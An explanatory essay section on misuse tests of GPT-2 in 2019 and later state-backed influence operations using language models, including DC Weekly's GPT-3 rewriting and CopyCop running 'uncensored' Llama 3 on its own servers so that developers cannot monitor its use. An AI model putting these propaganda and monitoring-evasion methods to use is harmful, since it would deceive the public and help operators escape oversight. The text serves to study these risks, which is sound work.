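### Other misuse tests of GPT-2 in 2019

FireEye did not ask outside readers to judge its generated posts, but two of the other groups that tested GPT-2 for misuse in 2019 showed its writing to readers.

One of these groups published in July, four months before FireEye. Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, imagined a low-skilled attacker who wants to flood a shopping site with fake reviews. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 for two weeks on 3.6 million Amazon reviews, and separately for five days on 560,000 Yelp reviews. They had the model write 20 new reviews from each real review they gave it. Only about two thirds of the new reviews kept the original's positive or negative opinion, so a second program picked out the ones that did.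 A filter like this would save a propagandist some reading, though it wouldn't detect texts that make no sense.

Eighty volunteers then tried to pick the one real review out of four, each cut to its first three sentences. When the fakes came from the fine-tuned model, the volunteers were right 25.9% of the time for Amazon and 28.3% for Yelp, compared with 25% for random guessing. This is good evidence for Tully and Foster's claim that a short fake only has to be "good enough". But reviews are easier to fake than political posts, because a reader can't check whether a stranger's shirt arrived with a hole in it, but may well know something about the people and events in a political post.

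FireEye's test was therefore an early attempt to misuse a fine-tuned GPT-2, but not the first. The closest in subject was by Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie at the Middlebury Institute. Solaiman and colleagues included their October 2019 report as an appendix. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each of four extremist ideologies. The training texts were manifestos by white supremacist attackers, translated speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist works by Lenin, Mao and others, and anarchist writings that included 22 issues of a magazine.

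The Middlebury team gave each model the opening "The greatest danger facing the world today is". It used the last sentence of the result as the next opening, did this three times, and joined the four pieces into one text. It made about 50 such texts per model and looked for the words that set each model's output apart. The measure it used, tf-idf, has several versions, of which a common one is

tf-idf(*w*, *d*) = *f*(*w*, *d*) × ln(*N* / *n*_*w*)

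Here *f*(*w*, *d*) is how often word *w* appears in text *d*, *N* is the number of texts, and *n*_*w* is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every text scores zero, because ln 1 = 0. The fine-tuned models' top words matched their ideologies, while the original GPT-2's covered a wide mix of subjects.

A model can reproduce an ideology's vocabulary more easily than it can argue for the ideology. One text from the white supremacist model attacked Christianity for several lines before it returned to attacking Islam. The team thought the model had drawn on a passage where the terrorist Anders Breivik set out his opponents' arguments to rebut them. FireEye's single model, trained on posts by trolls from both political sides, could have made a similar mistake, and FireEye did not report checking for it.

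Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied how believable people found news stories from GPT-2 models of different sizes. In an early survey, they chose the most readable three or four of every 20 stories, and people found those from the 355M model credible about 66% of the time. They did not hand-pick stories in their follow-up. Each of the three larger models generated 300 stories from the first sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was on a scale from 1 to 4.

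Kreps and McCain added the three ratings, which gives a total between 3 and 12, and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10. If they simply subtracted 2, the average rating per question is (score + 2) / 3.

| Model | Credibility score (1–10) | Average rating per question (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | 2.69 |
| 774M | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 2.97 |

The 355M model scored significantly lower on credibility than the other two, but the 774M and 1.5B models did not differ significantly from each other. All three scored above the middle of the scale. Kreps and McCain gave no score for the real article in this survey, so the figures don't show how close the models came to human journalism.

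Some readers noticed glaring mistakes, and one complained that a story by the 355M model had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars. Others excused the errors they noticed because the story seemed plausible, a pattern that Kreps's team also described for Brookings. A tweet has less room for contradictions than a news story, and the Middlebury researchers found that fine-tuning on narrow material tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human. The credibility score of 6.07 may therefore understate how credible FireEye's posts would have been. FireEye's contribution to this group of experiments was its use of training data from a real state-backed operation.

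### What the test meant for the release dispute

The argument over OpenAI's decision to withhold the larger models was still going on when FireEye published. According to Fortune (2025), many academic researchers thought the danger was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Hugh Zhang argued that releasing GPT-2 would make people safer by letting them all see what it did. He compared it with photo editing, saying that Stalin's doctored photographs worked because few people knew that photographs could be altered, while Photoshop did little damage because everybody knew. Zhang also thought that none of OpenAI's samples were good enough for direct misuse, but he later added a correction saying that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the selected ones than he had believed.

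Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried most about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Fake comments in favour of ending US net neutrality rules had been recognizable because their wording was almost identical, and GPT-2 could write any number of differently worded ones. He doubted that people could adapt as they had to Photoshop, because they rely on written and spoken language for almost all communication.

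FireEye's experiment supports Zelikman's view on feasibility. Zhang had judged stories from the original model, whereas fine-tuning made the output look much more like a troll's. Rahman and colleagues wrote that their research "reinforces this concern" about malicious use.

Critics of OpenAI could argue that FireEye used the 355M model, which had been public since May. Withholding the two larger models did not stop anyone from doing the same. Supporters of caution could reply that OpenAI should have withheld the 355M model too. FireEye's result can't settle this because it shows what people can do with a model, but not whether they would have managed without it.

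Zelikman conceded that governments and large companies, which had the most to gain from misuse, could build their own version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published a replication, *OpenGPT-2*, in the second half of 2019, before OpenAI released its largest model. So withholding GPT-2 could delay people without money or expertise, but it was unlikely to delay a state-backed organisation for long. The 1.5B model's Cornell scores were only slightly higher than the 774M model's, which weakened the case for continuing to withhold the larger model after August. OpenAI gave this small gain as a reason to release it.

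FireEye built its troll-post classifier from the same 355M model, so publishing the model also helped defenders, though they had other options. In May 2019 OpenAI published samples of text from all four models, which let researchers train machine-text detectors without having the larger models. OpenAI also found that RoBERTa made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of similar size.

### What OpenAI's monitoring could detect

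OpenAI found some talk of misuse on the public forums it watched, mostly after the first wave of press coverage, but this had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. OpenAI found only a few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code.

Governments' use of language models was harder to observe. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other models, but did not name the governments or say what the experiments were for. A capable group could have fine-tuned GPT-2 privately, as FireEye did, and OpenAI would have had no way of knowing. FireEye's finding that misuse was feasible is therefore compatible with OpenAI's statement, in the same month, that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

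The same report made a forecast that proved useful. Solaiman and colleagues thought GPT-2 still needed a lot of human oversight to produce consistently convincing messages, and expected this to encourage somebody to build an easy public service for generating text. Such a service could make misuse possible for unskilled people, though the researchers could not predict when.

### Fake faces came before fake text

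Propagandists first used AI to make pictures. Tully and Foster reported that by August 2020, FireEye was frequently finding fake accounts with AI-generated profile photos. The photos appeared in large networks that promoted pro-China messages about the Hong Kong protests and COVID-19, and on accounts that seemed to support officials in a region of Argentina. The operators of a pro-Cuban network had not cropped out the label naming the software that made the picture. Tully and Foster described no comparable campaign using machine-written text.

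Three years later, FireEye's successor Mandiant had "not yet observed operations using LLMs", or large language models, according to *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited* (Cantos, Riddell and Revelli, 17 August 2023). By then it had found AI-generated profile photos in operations aligned with countries including Russia, China, Iran, Ethiopia and Mexico.

Convenience probably explains much of the difference. Anyone could get a new face by visiting thispersondoesnotexist.com, and Cantos and colleagues thought this easy access had helped make fake faces common. FireEye's method took more effort, and an operation that already employed writers had less reason to use it.

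Fake faces are also easier for investigators to notice. Early ones often had misshapen ears, mismatched earrings or stray hairs, while a short AI post may show no obvious sign of being machine-written. Mandiant's failure to find AI text is therefore weaker evidence that none was used than a failure to find fake photos would have been.

In May 2024, OpenAI reported on covert influence operations it had found among its own customers. These included two Russian campaigns, Bad Grammar and Doppelganger, and the Chinese campaign Spamouflage, which Mandiant calls DRAGONBRIDGE. Bad Grammar is the most similar to FireEye's experiment, because it used OpenAI's models to write short political comments for Telegram. OpenAI judged that its models had not meaningfully increased these campaigns' audiences. Mandiant had likewise seen little engagement with DRAGONBRIDGE's AI-generated images in 2023.

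Google reported similar use of its Gemini models in January 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Iranian groups used Gemini the most, for research and for writing content, while Chinese and Russian influence operators mainly adapted material to local audiences and worked on their messaging. In 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a shift by adversaries to "industrial-scale" use of generative models. The first development it listed was a criminal group's hacking tool, so the phrase is not a measure of propaganda.

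### DC Weekly

The best evidence on how AI text affects a working operation comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-run website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. It began using OpenAI's GPT-3 around 20 September 2023, five weeks after Mandiant's report. The operators exposed their use of the model by publishing some of its notes along with the articles, including a note that the article took a critical tone towards US support for the war in Ukraine.

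In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues compared 22,889 articles from before and after DC Weekly began using GPT-3. Before the change, the site mostly copied articles from partisan sites such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced the source's name with its own. Afterwards, it took stories from Fox News and Russian state media and had GPT-3 rewrite them with the slant its operators wanted. Two of the study's four authors, Linvill and Warren, had gathered one of the collections of IRA tweets that FireEye used for training.

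Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues compared the new rate with a busy earlier period. A comparison with the slow two months just before the change would have made the increase look larger. The researchers could not rule out that something else inside the operation changed at the same time. It's also unclear why rewriting articles would be faster than copying them. The operators also used AI to score incoming stories by importance, which could have sped up the choice of what to publish.

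The range of subjects appeared to widen as well. Wack and colleagues estimated what share *p*ᵢ of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

An article on a single topic has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two topics has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. The average entropy per article rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures how mixed the individual articles were rather than how varied the whole site was, so a site could publish 28 articles on 28 different topics and still average 0. The site's wider choice of sources is more direct evidence that its coverage broadened.

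Wack and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with articles from both periods and found that the AI-assisted ones were still as persuasive. The use of AI thus coincided with more output and no measured change in persuasiveness. The earlier articles were a fairly demanding comparison because their writers wrote for partisan audiences. This kind of evidence is scarce. In 2024, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* noted that few studies had used social science methods to assess the risk.

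Persuasion may also be the wrong test for some operations. The Brookings article described the IRA's aim as entrenching attitudes that people already held. A post can do that without changing anyone's mind, so a survey that measures changes in opinion could miss its effect.

Some of DC Weekly's stories did reach a large audience. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated its false claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. But that story was one of over a dozen carefully crafted fictions that the site ran alongside routine AI-written articles. The routine articles mainly made the site look like a real newspaper, so that readers would trust the fictions. They contributed indirectly to the yacht story's success, and nobody has measured how much.

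DC Weekly's method was simpler than FireEye's because its operators could tell GPT-3 in plain English what tone to take, instead of collecting old propaganda for fine-tuning. Newer models could follow such instructions, which removed most of the technical work that FireEye had done in 2019. People still chose the goals and invented the important lies. This fits Georgetown University researchers' earlier finding about GPT-3, reported by Axios, that no autonomous system could replace the whole IRA, but that the technology could be powerful when experienced operators used it.

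### CopyCop and its own language models

Operators who use a company's language model risk losing their accounts, and the company can read their requests. DC Weekly belonged to a larger Russian network that the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports new evidence that the network now avoids both risks by running language models on its own servers. Recorded Future found that CopyCop was likely writing articles with two "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3, modified to refuse fewer requests. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, reportedly helped pay for the equipment.

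This is the closest known case to what FireEye warned about, because a state-backed operation took a freely published model and ran it where the developer could not monitor its use. The operation's models have eight billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as FireEye's, and write news articles rather than the tweets FireEye generated. Recorded Future's finding is about who runs the models, and it doesn't establish that the operators fine-tuned them on their own earlier propaganda, the way FireEye fine-tuned its model on the IRA's posts.

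By the time of the September report, CopyCop had set up more than 300 websites in 2025 and had started publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Most of this output attracted little attention. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, 29 only republished rewritten news. Those 29 had not carried the network's original stories or been mentioned on social media.

Recorded Future nevertheless considered CopyCop's impact significant compared with other Russian networks. Its targeted stories regularly drew high engagement from real users, and some had entered mainstream political debate. These stories often relied on deepfakes, long dossiers or interviews with fake whistleblowers, and pro-Russian influencers helped to spread them. As with DC Weekly, most of the articles were machine-written, but most of the attention went to stories that people had planned and promoted.
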